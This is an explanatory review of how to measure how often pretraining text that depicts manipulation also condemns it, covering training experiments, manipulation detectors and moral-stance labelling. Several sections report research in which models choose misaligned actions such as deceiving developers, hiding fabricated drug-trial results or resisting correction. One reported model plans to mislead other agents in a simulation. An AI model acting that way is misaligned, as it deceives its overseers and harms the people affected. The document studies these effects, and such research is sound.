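# Estimating how often pretraining text that depicts manipulation also condemns it

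## What the rate measures and why it matters to AI training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for other people. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the web, and train a model to predict what comes next in it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This first stage is called pretraining, and the collection is called the pretraining corpus. A much smaller stage, post-training, then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

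A lot of pretraining text shows people manipulating one another. Iago uses a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. A newspaper describes how a romance scammer emptied a widow's savings, a forum poster asks whether a partner's guilt trips are normal, and a sales manual explains how to make a customer feel that time is running out. Some of these texts make it clear that the conduct is wrong, while others report it without comment or recommend it. The condemnation rate is the share of these texts that condemn the manipulation they depict. There seems to be no direct published estimate of this rate, so any figure has to be inferred from studies that measured something related.

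### Manipulation, and texts that depict it

Manipulation means influencing someone by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or applying hidden pressure, instead of giving open reasons. Borderline cases are hard to classify. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that an AI assistant may influence people only through evidence, demonstration and argument. In one test question for that rule, an official wants more households to join a town's voluntary composting scheme. Publishing the real landfill figures is allowed. The official would break the rule by enrolling everybody automatically with an online opt-out, leaving a free caddy on the doorstep before asking for a pledge, or using a door tag to tell residents that most of the block already composts.

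Many marketing staff would call the last three ordinary practice. Including borderline practices in the definition means counting the pages that describe them, and few people write disapprovingly about practices such as giving out free samples. A broad definition will therefore probably give a lower condemnation rate than a narrow one that covers only fraud and abuse.

Depicting manipulation also differs from manipulating the reader. A phishing email that asks for a bank password manipulates whoever opens it. A bank's warning page about such emails depicts manipulation, and so does a guide for would-be phishers, since it teaches the act. The rate should count only depictions. Web scrapes contain plenty of fake reviews and scam adverts, whose writers have good reason not to condemn what they are doing. Including these would lower the rate without showing how people judge manipulation when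 they write about it. Some pages both depict manipulation and contain it, such as a bank warning that reproduces a phishing email in full.

Condemnation is a signal in the text that the act is wrong. A writer can state it outright or leave it implied, for instance by dwelling on what the victim lost. With those terms in place, the rate is a conditional share:

P(condemned | manipulation depicted) = texts that depict manipulation and condemn it ÷ all texts that depict manipulation

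The vertical bar means "given that", so the rate covers only text that depicts manipulation. Doubling the number of recipes in a corpus doesn't change it. The rate also doesn't measure how common depictions of manipulation are. A corpus that condemns nine of its ten depictions has the same 90% rate as one that condemns nine million of ten million, though the second contains a million times as many uncondemned depictions.

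### Incidents, documents or tokens

"Texts" in that formula hides a choice. Take an invented corpus of six documents.

| Document | Incidents of manipulation | Incidents condemned | Tokens | Condemns overall? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Novel about a con artist | 12 | 3 | 120,000 | No |
| Report of a fraud trial | 1 | 1 | 800 | Yes |
| Forum thread about a controlling partner | 2 | 2 | 1,200 | Yes |
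| Guide to high-pressure selling | 5 | 0 | 2,000 | No |
| Newspaper advice column | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Soup recipe | 0 | – | 600 | Not counted |

The same six pages give three correct rates, depending on whether we count incidents, documents or tokens. Of the 21 incidents, 7 are condemned (33%). Of the 5 documents, 3 condemn manipulation (60%). Those three documents contain 3,000 of the 125,000 tokens in texts that depict manipulation (2.4%).

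Now suppose a second reader decides that the novel does condemn its con artist, because of how the last chapter treats him. The incident count stays at 33%, assuming the reader doesn't reclassify any individual scenes. But this one judgement raises the document count to 80% and the token count from 2.4% to 98.4%.

Counting by token arguably matches training most closely, since a model learns from its prediction of each token and a long novel supplies far more of them than a forum post. But it can credit all 120,000 tokens of a novel to condemnation when only a few paragraphs contain any. Counting by document avoids that problem but gives a short post the same weight as a long novel, which also distorts the rate. Counting by incident comes closest to measuring how often depicted manipulation is condemned, but it requires finding every incident.

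The corpus that Minder and colleagues used contains between two and seven copies of some documents, because its compilers wanted to give good-quality text more weight. A rate that counts each unique page once could therefore differ noticeably from a rate over the text as the model processes it, even if both use the same unit. None of these choices is wrong, but a percentage is close to useless if its unit isn't stated.

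### Does depicted behaviour change a model?

A model that learns to continue stories about liars learns something about how to lie. Whether it then lies as an assistant may depend on how the training text presented the lying. If so, developers would want to know how often the text they already have condemns it. This argument assumes that descriptions of behaviour in the corpus affect the finished model's behaviour, and that the judgement attached to those descriptions matters too. The first assumption has decent experimental support, at least for text about AI.

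In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch to find out whether text about badly behaved AI produces badly behaved AI, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Here, an "aligned" model acts as its developers intend, while a misaligned one might deceive them, grab resources or resist being switched off.

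All four models were trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, better-quality material. The first model received this data unchanged. For the second, the team removed most text about AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth received the same data as the first, plus synthetic documents in which an AI chose either the misaligned or the aligned action. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens, and other language models wrote them as news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on.

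The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it appear compliant while being loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios the team drew from articles and podcasts but not those from a textbook, so the textbook scenarios are the better check on whether the effect extends beyond what the documents covered.

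| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The added bad examples raised the score by only six points on questions that matched the documents and had no effect elsewhere. Good examples had a far bigger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Much of that effect also survived post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model with added misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary model after post-training, so more bad text does not always make a model worse.

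Tice and colleagues varied what the AI did in the documents but not whether the text condemned it, which limits what their results can show about the condemnation rate. They did not compare models trained on the same misdeeds with and without disapproval. The aligned documents also explained why the AI avoided the other option, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the good example from the effect of the reasons against the bad one.

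The blocklist result is weak evidence that depictions of bad behavior may do damage even when the text condemns them. One stage of the filter targeted non-human intelligences that the text mentions with negative sentiment, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Writing that casts a machine as a villain arguably condemns it already, yet removing such text along with the rest lowered the misalignment score. However, the filter also removed a large amount of neutral discussion of AI, so removing the villains may have contributed little to the drop.

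### Adding moral comment to the corpus

Minder and colleagues came closer to testing the second link, because they left the depicted behaviour unchanged and added judgement of it. They used a classifier to score every document in a corpus of 500 billion tokens (about 500 million documents) for harmfulness. They then selected every document above a threshold, plus a random sample of harmless documents with the same total number of tokens. Their own audit found that the threshold was over-inclusive. The full selection came to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus.

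Another language model then wrote a reflection, averaging 53 tokens, for each selected document. The reflections use the first person, respond to the values at stake in the preceding text, and cite articles from a 35-article "constitution", the rule set that contains the composting rule. Each reflection appears at a random point in its document, after a special marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in conversation. This is meant to expose the model to one consistent moral voice throughout pretraining, so that post-training can attach the assistant to that voice.

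To check whether the result held on a different test, the team used an existing set of dilemmas in which an AI must choose between two actions, at least one of them risky. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The 3-billion-parameter models trained with reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than a plain model with identical post-training. Deception was among the categories with the largest gains. However, the plain model did best on dilemmas about resisting human correction.

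The gain was only 2.2 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, the gap was still only 2.8 points when pretraining finished. Most of the final gain appeared during post-training, and only when the post-training replies used the same reflective voice. Introducing the reflections only near the end of pretraining produced no gain on the dilemmas at either size. Minder and colleagues expect larger models to gain more because the gain grew with size. They may be right, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and their error margins don't include the variation that would come from repeating the training runs.

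The reflections differ considerably from ordinary condemnation. When a novelist or reporter condemns a swindler, the judgement is part of the text and shapes what follows. The team, by contrast, deliberately blocked the rest of each document from drawing on the reflection, so the human-written text continues as if nobody had commented. Each reflection is also written in the voice of the future assistant, unlike a newspaper column. Measured in tokens, reflections appear as often on harmless pages as on harmful ones.

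Two variations of the recipe suggest that these features matter. When the reflections were written in the third person, more like ordinary human commentary, performance on a test of the constitution's rules fell close to that of the plain model. Restricting the reflections to harmful pages also weakened the results, which would be surprising if the benefit came only from disapproval of bad conduct, although that version presumably contained fewer reflections overall. The team ran both variations only at the smaller size, where the effect was already small: the full recipe scored 37% on the constitution test and the plain model 26%, while guessing gives 25%.

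### Is it judgement, or just a gloomy tone?

Text that condemns manipulation tends to be bleak. If such text changed a model, the cause may have been the bleak tone rather than the moral judgement. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) controlled for tone, but it studied a different question, which was whether descriptions of the people who use AI affect how a model treats people.

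They continued training a finished model, Qwen3-32B, rather than pretraining one from scratch. They produced four matched sets of documents from the same 1,625 everyday scenarios, changing only the motive attributed to most users. In the prosocial set, people use AI to help others. In the antisocial set, they use it to deceive, coerce and manipulate. The other two sets depict legitimate self-interest and simply getting a task done.

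Training on the antisocial documents, which depict manipulative humans, was enough to make a model plan to manipulate others. In a fishing simulation, the researchers placed one such model among four ordinary ones that shared a lake. In all 15 runs, the antisocial model privately planned in the first month to mislead the others, and the lake collapsed before the twelve months were up. A model trained on these documents also attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

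To control for tone, Kumar and colleagues trained further models on emotional stories of good and bad luck, such as an orchard that flourishes or one that a late frost ruins. Nobody in these stories is to blame. The misfortune stories were very bleak, with an average rating of −1.69 on a scale from −2 to +2, but the model trained on them did not become suspicious of people in the way the antisocial model did. The control models portrayed users as manipulative in 4% of their descriptions, compared with 36% for the antisocial model.

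The controls make it slightly less likely that gloom alone explains what happens when a model trains on text about manipulation. They do not test condemnation, because they remove all the human conduct that could be condemned. They also failed to produce usable results in the fishing simulation, where the most striking manipulation occurred.

The antisocial documents may be more informative than the control. In one published sample, a newspaper article describes a product manager who uses AI to inflate a project's prospects. The article calls the manager's claims falsehoods and the resulting budget increase unearned, and its headline describes the predominant use of AI as exploitative. A model trained on a corpus with documents like this one still planned deceptions, despite the disapproving language. Without a second version of the corpus that omits the disapproval, it is impossible to tell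 whether the disapproval weakened the effect, strengthened it or made no difference.

Condemnation might plausibly have no effect. The antisocial documents present manipulation as what most users do, and a text can deplore a practice while teaching that it is normal. Outraged articles about scams, for example, are still evidence that people run scams. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier work in which models adopted claims even though the training documents marked them as false, and marking a practice as wrong might fail in the same way. But a moral judgement is not a correction of fact, and the reflections experiment suggests that some kinds of moral comment do have an effect.

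Researchers could settle whether condemnation protects a model by writing two versions of a large set of stories and reports about the same acts of manipulation, one with the condemnation and one without. They would keep the events, genres and lengths equal and train otherwise identical models on each version. The result would determine how useful the condemnation rate is to a developer. If condemnation protects a model, a corpus that already condemns 90% of the manipulation it depicts leaves little room for improvement, while one that condemns 20% leaves a lot. If condemnation makes no difference, the amount of depicted manipulation would matter more than the rate.

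## Finding text that depicts manipulation

Measuring the condemnation rate starts with finding the texts that depict manipulation, because they form the denominator. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so software has to pick out the candidates. Someone can later discard the pages it picks by mistake, but a depiction it misses never gets a stance label.

### Searching for words

A keyword search returns every document that contains at least one word or phrase from a list. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) searched 617 film scripts this way for manipulative conversations. The list had phrases that often come up in manipulation, such as "nobody cares about me", and was narrowed to 175. To match, a sentence had to contain every word of a short phrase, but only 70% of the words of a phrase longer than ten words. The search returned 1,406 candidate dialogues.

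Searching for things manipulators say finds only text in which a manipulator speaks. It will miss a narrator's summary of how a husband cut his wife off from her friends, and a sales manual's advice to mention that only two rooms are left. Searching for words about manipulation, such as "gaslighting" or "con artist", would catch more reports and advice columns, but it would miss text that shows manipulation without naming it. For example, a search for "manipulation" wouldn't find *Othello*, which doesn't contain the word.

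Searching a whole pretraining corpus requires an index that lists the documents where each word occurs. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built search and counting tools and used them to analyse ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. A researcher can enter a phrase or a combination of terms and get back the matching documents and their number. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed 1.5 terabytes of Italian, German, Swiss German and French web text from FineWeb-2. Their system takes a file of hundreds or thousands of keywords and returns the number of hits for each, along with snippets of the surrounding text. Every search took less than two seconds. The snippets are useful here because a few words of context sometimes show whether the writer disapproves of the manipulation.

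The newer tool *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text in under 0.3 seconds and also matches words with similar meanings, so a search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympics silver medalist". But it compares text word by word and can't match "U.S." with "United States". A search for "guilt-tripped her" would probably miss "reminded her of everything he had given up".

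All of these tools count strings of text, and what a string means can vary a lot between corpora. When Elazar and colleagues used a fixed pattern to find phone numbers, 94% of the matches they checked in one web corpus were real, compared with only 7% in a collection of image captions. When they measured toxic language, the lowest share in any corpus was 1% of documents with a trained classifier and 0.01% with a word list. Phone numbers and insults are much easier to spot than manipulation, so a keyword count of manipulation deserves even less trust.

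### Detectors and the dialogues they learn from

A trained detector gives a passage a label, such as "manipulative", or a score. It learns from examples that people have labelled, so in principle it can recognise manipulation in a passage that contains no telltale word. The main limitation is the supply of labelled examples, which are mostly short conversations.

Wang and colleagues' film dialogues were the first large set. Others have since tried to get closer to real life. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) uses courtroom transcripts, including some from staged television courts. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses unscripted talk from web videos. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz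 and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes involving teenagers that a language model wrote and people then edited. Its annotators looked for social influence in general, which is broader than manipulation.

| Dataset | Material | Texts | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MentalManip (Wang and colleagues) | Film dialogues | 4,000 | 0.60 |
| MultiManip (Khanna and colleagues) | *Survivor* conversations | 220 | 0.43 |
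| LegalCon (Sheshanarayana and colleagues) | Courtroom transcripts | 1,063 | 0.68 |
| ReaMent (Gao and colleagues) | Web videos | 5,000 | 0.52 |
| IMPACTeen (Szczęsny and colleagues) | Generated scenes with teenagers | 1,021 | 0.41 |

The last column gives kappa, a measure of annotator agreement, for whether the text contains any manipulation (or, for IMPACTeen, influence). A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The teams used different versions of kappa, so small differences in the table mean little. But in every dataset, trained annotators often disagreed about whether a text belonged in the denominator.

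Language models can label text for less money than human annotators, but a detector's score on such labels partly measures how well it agrees with the model that produced them. This applies to the dataset from *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), which was labelled by a system built on GPT. Two graduate students checked a sample of 100.

Language models can also screen text without special training, given only a passage and an instruction. Wang and colleagues screened the film dialogues with GPT-4, then checked 1,378 that it had flagged and found only 464 to be manipulative. The model tended to label swearing and general nastiness as manipulation. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 dialogues without manipulation.

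Gao and colleagues tested more recent models on three of the datasets. The table below shows how often each model was right. The first row gives the score for calling every dialogue manipulative, which equals the share of manipulative dialogues in each test set.

| Detector | Film dialogues | Web videos | Courtrooms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Manipulative" every time | 69% | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 73% | 71% | 65% |
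| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 71% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained for the task | 79% | 80% | 91% |

The general-purpose models barely beat a detector that ignores the text. Judging by its scores, GPT-5 Chat flagged about 85% of the web-video dialogues that contained no manipulation, but it missed more than half of the manipulative dialogues in the courtroom transcripts. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, which may well do better. But the film and web-video tests included only dialogues on which every annotator agreed, so they left out the hardest cases.

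A small model with task-specific training did best, but it still flagged 86 of the 199 clean web-video dialogues, or 43%. At that rate, false positives would far outnumber correct detections in a corpus where manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 documents in 10,000 depict manipulation. A detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 43% of the rest would flag about 4,350 documents, of which about 2% would depict manipulation. The real false-positive rate would probably be lower, because a recipe is easier to rule out than a tense conversation, and the researchers had selected many of their clean dialogues because they looked suspicious.

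These datasets also differ from a pretraining corpus. The web-video dialogues average 80 words, and none of the five sets is built to test whether a detector can recognise manipulation in a whole novel or a how-to page. Their labels also don't separate text that depicts manipulation from text that practises it, so a detector trained on them might flag a phishing email as readily as a story about one.

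### Manipulation depends on intent

Manipulation is harder to identify in text than slurs or violence because it depends much more on the speaker's intent. A list of slurs is enough to find most slurs, and a stabbing is violent whatever the attacker had in mind. But "I'm only telling you this because I care" can be sincere or an attempt at control. Gao and colleagues point out that the intent usually emerges over several turns of a conversation, each of which may look harmless.

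This is why detectors of toxic language don't transfer well. Wang and colleagues trained models on seven existing datasets of abusive language and mental distress, but this did little to help the models find manipulation. Emotional tone was no more useful, since joy and anger were the two most common emotions both in the film dialogues with manipulation and in those without it.

People also find intent hard to judge. In the teenage scenes, Szczęsny and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on whether the target gave in (a kappa of 0.91, excluding the many cases they found too hard to assess) and fairly well on how strongly the target resisted (0.68). Agreement fell to 0.30 on how clearly the influencer's intention showed. In one scene, a mother tells her son that nobody will take him seriously in ripped jeans. Two annotators marked her intention as openly expressed but described it differently.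 One, from the teenage group, thought she wanted him to stop expressing himself through clothes. The other, a communication expert, thought she wanted him to take better care of his appearance, though the expert also listed making him afraid of other people's judgement.

Language models may be especially likely to miss a bad motive that a text leaves unstated. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how people and Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, explained a character's behaviour in a whistleblowing story. The character, an insurance employee, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, the employee keeps quiet or reports it internally, to the regulator or to a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people had read the story and written why they thought the employee acted that way. Wu and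 Shi had Gemma complete a sentence about the employee's motive 100 times for each version.

Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the version, named a hostile motive, such as wanting to harm or embarrass the colleagues. 0 to 1% of Gemma's completions did. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With a control sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, it was 0 to 7%. So Gemma can produce a hostile motive when the text provides a reason for one, but it rarely does so unprompted.

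Wu and Shi also tested whether the model's ratings understated the motives it detected. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a motive from the model's internal activity, and compared the readings with the model's own ratings of a similar story about a doctor. For the hostile and selfish motives, the two did not differ measurably. This suggests that the model detects little malice, so prompting it for franker ratings might not help much.

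The study is about a whistleblower, whose action many readers admire, and the model was never asked to detect manipulation, so applying the results here is an inference. If a screening model reads stories the same way, it will tend to find manipulation when the author spells out the motive and miss it when readers must infer the motive. The courtroom results fit this pattern, but the film and web-video results point the other way, since the models flagged manipulation nearly everywhere in those. The prompt may explain some of the difference. Asking a model whether a dialogue is manipulative suggests a possible bad motive, whereas asking it to explain someone's behaviour does not. The screening prompt could therefore change the denominator of the condemnation rate quite a lot, and anyone who reports that rate should publish the prompt too.

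### Condemned manipulation is easier to find

A detector probably finds condemned manipulation more easily than uncondemned manipulation, so the estimated rate of condemnation would be too high. If the detector missed both equally often, the estimate would rest on fewer texts but still be about right.

Take 1,000 texts that depict manipulation, of which 400 (40%) condemn it. Suppose that the detector finds 90% of the condemning texts but only 50% of the others, and that human readers have already removed any false positives. It returns 360 condemning texts and 300 others. The observed rate is then

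0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.30) = 0.36 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 55%

Nobody has mislabelled a single text, and the estimate is still 15 points too high. More generally, if c is the true rate, r₁ is the detector's recall on condemning texts (the share of them that it finds) and r₂ is its recall on the rest, then

observed rate = c·r₁ ÷ (c·r₁ + (1 − c)·r₂)

Only the ratio of r₁ to r₂ affects the result. A much worse detector, which finds 45% of the condemning texts and 25% of the others, also gives 55%. A detector that finds 50% of both gives the correct 40%. Similar recall for both kinds of text is therefore more important than high overall recall. The next table shows how the error changes with the true rate, for the detector in the example and for a more lopsided one.

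| True condemnation rate | Observed, with recall of 90% and 50% | Observed, with recall of 80% and 20% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 31% | 50% |
| 40% | 55% | 73% |
| 60% | 73% | 86% |
| 80% | 88% | 94% |

These recall figures are invented, and there seem to be no published measurements of the real ones. The main reason to expect the bias to run in this direction is that writers who condemn manipulation tend to name it. An advice columnist who thinks a reader's boyfriend is gaslighting her will probably say so, and may explain what he is trying to achieve. A keyword search can then find the word, and a language model can recognise the motive. Someone who recommends similar behaviour has good reason to call it something else, such as "creating urgency" or "handling objections" in a sales guide, or "keeping her interested" in a dating guide.

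Some guides, however, advertise manipulation by name, and an encyclopedia article can define gaslighting without judging it. A novel may condemn a liar only through what happens to the victims, and a detector could easily miss it. If enough of the condemnation in a corpus is this indirect, the bias shrinks or even reverses.

The bias could also create false differences between genres. Suppose 40% of the news reports that depict manipulation condemn it, and so do 40% of the novels. If a detector finds 80% of the condemning reports, because they use words like "fraud", but only 20% of the other reports, and finds condemning and non-condemning novels equally often, the condemnation rate will appear to be 73% in news and 40% in fiction.

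A screening prompt that asks a model to look for "abusive" or "unethical" influence can make the problem worse, because it steers the model towards texts that use such language. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong, and the screening prompt should do the same.

Researchers can check for the bias by reading some of what the detector rejects. Gao and colleagues did part of this when they built their dataset. They began with 102,000 dialogues from web videos and used a language model and key phrases to flag likely cases. They then added a random selection of unflagged dialogues and sent 9,401 dialogues in total to annotators, which left more than 92,000 unread. If 2% of those contained manipulation, the annotators never saw about 1,850 manipulative dialogues, compared with the 3,417 in the finished dataset.

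Researchers can also skip the keyword search and start from a random sample of the corpus, as Mendu and colleagues did when they screened a million web pages for harmful content. This removes the bias of the keyword list, but the screening can still miss uncondemned depictions more often than condemned ones. To correct the rate, researchers need separate recall figures for texts that condemn manipulation and texts that don't. Getting these figures requires people to read a random sample of the rejected pages and label the stance of every depiction they find.

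## Deciding whether a text condemns what it depicts

After researchers find the texts that depict manipulation, they have to label each one's stance as condemning, neutral, approving, instructing or mixed. A biography that admires a con artist's nerve but pities the people he ruined would be mixed. Condemning and neutral texts are the hardest to tell apart, because writers often disapprove of something without saying so.

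### What counts as condemnation

The clearest sign of condemnation is a statement that the act was wrong. Loaded wording is less direct, as when a reporter writes that a salesman "preyed on" pensioners instead of "sold to" them. A warning such as "never send money to someone you haven't met" implies that the scam is wrong. A story told from the victim's viewpoint can condemn a manipulator without stating a judgement.

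A labeller should also record who makes the judgement: the author, the narrator, a character, a quoted source or someone who comments later. When a court reporter quotes a judge who calls a fraud wicked, the judge condemns it, but the reporter may only be passing the remark on. The labeller should record the distance between the act and the judgement too, since it can be anything from one sentence to three hundred pages.

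The five invented passages below show how much these choices affect whether a passage counts as condemning what it depicts. The strict scheme counts a passage only if the author or narrator says outright that the act is wrong. The loose scheme counts it if any voice, anywhere in the document, gives any sign of disapproval.

| Passage | Signal and voice | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice column: "Your brother invented an illness to get your savings. That was wrong." | Explicit judgement, author | Yes | Yes |
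| Court report: "Dunn told the widow that her late husband had owed him £9,000. The judge called the lie wicked." | Explicit judgement, quoted source | No | Yes |
| Novel: "Mara read his message again and cancelled dinner with her sister. Soon there would be nobody left to cancel on." | Victim's viewpoint, narrator | No | Yes |
| Forum thread: "I told Mum I'd stop visiting unless she cleared my card. Worked in a day." Another user replies that this is blackmail. | Explicit judgement, later commenter | No | Yes |
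| Sales guide: "Say there are only two left, even if the stockroom is full. Don't overdo it or they'll catch on." | None | No | No |

The condemnation rate is 20% under the strict scheme and 80% under the loose one. It is 60% if the condemnation must be stated outright but can come from anyone, and 40% if it can be implied but must come from the author or narrator. The sales guide contains a warning that protects the seller, and a labeller who treated every warning as condemnation would reach 100%.

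The strict scheme misses most of the ways novelists condemn what they depict, while the loose one counts a boast as condemned if a stranger objected to it. It is safer to record the signal, the voice and the distance separately, so that anyone can calculate either rate from the same labels. Existing audits of web data use coarser labels, such as "topical" for pages that discuss a harm, whether neutrally or to condemn it.

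### Counting moral words

The easiest way to look for moral judgement is to count words. The best-known word list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009, has 295 words and word stems. It follows moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. A program counts the words in each category and divides by the length of the text, so three "cheating" words in a 200-word article give a score of 1.5%. Later lists have two or three thousand words. One of them, *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025), outperformed earlier lists in most of its tests.

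A word count measures how much moral vocabulary a text contains, but not what those words refer to. This is a serious problem for texts that depict manipulation, because manipulators use a lot of moral vocabulary. "After all I've done for you, how can you betray me like this?" is a guilt trip, and it scores as morally charged even if the narrator doesn't comment on it. The passage about Mara, which arguably condemns her partner, contains no moral words.

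A count also doesn't show whose view the words express. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Moral reckoning*, give the example of a German conservative who told parliament that the Greens had called for "fair digital markets". With a word list, this counts as the conservative's own appeal to fairness. Trained coders marked the moral language in German party manifestos, and the team compared the results with five word lists. The two coders' scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the lists produced scores that correlated significantly with the coders' on all four moral foundations compared. Only about a fifth of the moral passages named an abstract value such as freedom. Most described actions and goals without strongly moral words.

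Two writers may use the same word to mean different things. In *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, Kraft and Klemmensen found that liberal and conservative politicians in their data used the same moral terms with different meanings.

### Models trained on moral labels

Unlike a word list, a trained classifier can take context into account. MoralBERT, for example, is a set of ten models trained on social media posts. Each model covers one half of one of the five pairs, such as cheating in the fairness/cheating pair, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to express it.

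Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, ran MoralBERT and five other tools on 810 manifestos from 29 countries. The tools barely agreed with one another, apart from two versions of the same word list. Stecker and Hopp then repeated an earlier study of whether a party's cultural ideology predicts its moral language. For some foundations, switching tools reversed the relationship. They compared the tools with each other rather than with human labels, so we can't tell from their results which tool was right. A researcher who picks one of these tools because it is popular could easily get a result that another tool would reverse.

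*EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024) has the existing label closest to condemnation. Its annotators marked 45,199 events, meaning single actions or occurrences, in 400 news articles. For each event, they decided whether the article's author, or the source if the event appeared in a quotation, judged it morally. If so, they chose one of ten labels, such as "fairness" or "cheating". They found a moral judgement on 21% of the events, and 72% of those judgements were negative.

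Annotators agreed only moderately on whether the text judged an event (a kappa of 0.53). When they agreed that it did, they agreed more on the type of judgement (0.72). Deciding whether a judgement is present matters most for the condemnation rate, and the table shows how well automatic methods did this.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word list | 36% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 59% |
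| GPT-4 | 59% | 61% |
| Model trained on these labels | 62% | 65% |

Picking events at random would give 21% precision, so the word list is only modestly better than guessing. GPT-4 came close to the trained model without any training on the task, and much stronger models now exist.

These labels would still need work before anyone could use them to measure condemnation, because they don't separate the author's judgements from those of quoted sources. In one article, Donald Trump says that the time for "empty talk" is over, and the talk gets the label "cheating", though the reporter may not share Trump's judgement.

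Lei and colleagues also compared moral judgement with opinion in general, using 70 articles that already had opinion labels. They found that 57% of the events with a moral judgement had no opinion label, and 59% of the events with an opinion label had no moral judgement. For example, a reviewer who calls a con artist's scheme clumsy expresses a negative opinion of it without saying that it was wrong.

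### Stance towards a particular act

Sentiment analysis measures whether the emotional tone of a text is positive or negative, which is different from its stance. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and gives the example of a writer who is excited to see Trump leave the White House. The sentiment is positive, but the stance towards Trump is negative. For the condemnation rate, the proposition would be something like "what this person did was wrong". Someone who writes "I'm so happy my sister saw through him" probably agrees with it, despite the cheerful tone. "I hate losing a sale because I was too honest" is gloomy, but its writer probably doesn't agree.

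Stance detection fits better than sentiment analysis because it requires a target. According to *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), the target can be an event, and the text doesn't have to name it. A classifier could therefore identify the passage's stance on the manipulation of Mara even though the passage never describes it as manipulation.

An older experiment shows how ignoring the target of an opinion can lead to errors about stance. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how well a system could infer stance when given each tweet's correct sentiment and whether its opinion was about the target. One measure was the F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. It was 61.0 for tweets with an opinion about the target and 15.7 for tweets with an opinion about something else.

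A text that depicts manipulation may criticize something other than the manipulation. An article on a romance scam may attack the bank for refusing a refund, the police for being slow, or the victim for being gullible, and it can be harsh throughout without ever condemning the scammer. The question put to a classifier should therefore name the act, as in "Does this text present Dunn's lie about the debt as wrong?" This adds a step, because the lie has to be identified first.

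### The Moralization Corpus

A language model can answer a question like that if it is given a codebook, a set of written labelling instructions. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer et al., 2025) tested this approach on a related task. It defines a moralization as a passage that uses a moral value to support a demand, such as a call to stop eating meat because animals suffer. The demand can be implicit, as when someone calls for equal pay by complaining that women still earn less than men despite a constitutional right to equality.

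The researchers built their corpus of 11,503 German snippets in four steps. They started with 130 German words such as "guilt" and "fairness" and expanded the list to 3,000, using data on which words tend to occur together. They then searched large text collections for five-sentence snippets containing at least one of these words. Next they developed a labelling scheme, which annotators applied over several rounds of labelling and review.

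The scheme treats a moralization as a frame with three parts: the moral value, the demand and the people involved. Each person or group has a role, such as making the demand, being asked to act, or standing to gain or lose. A similar frame would suit condemnation, with slots for the act, the manipulator, the victim and the person who judges. Annotators would then have to record what the text condemns and who condemns it, which a yes-or-no label does not require.

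Two annotators agreed well on whether a snippet was a moralization (a kappa of 0.71). The share varied a lot between genres.

| Genre | Snippets that moralize |
|---|---:|
| Non-fiction books | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 7.3% |
| Court reports | 12.1% |
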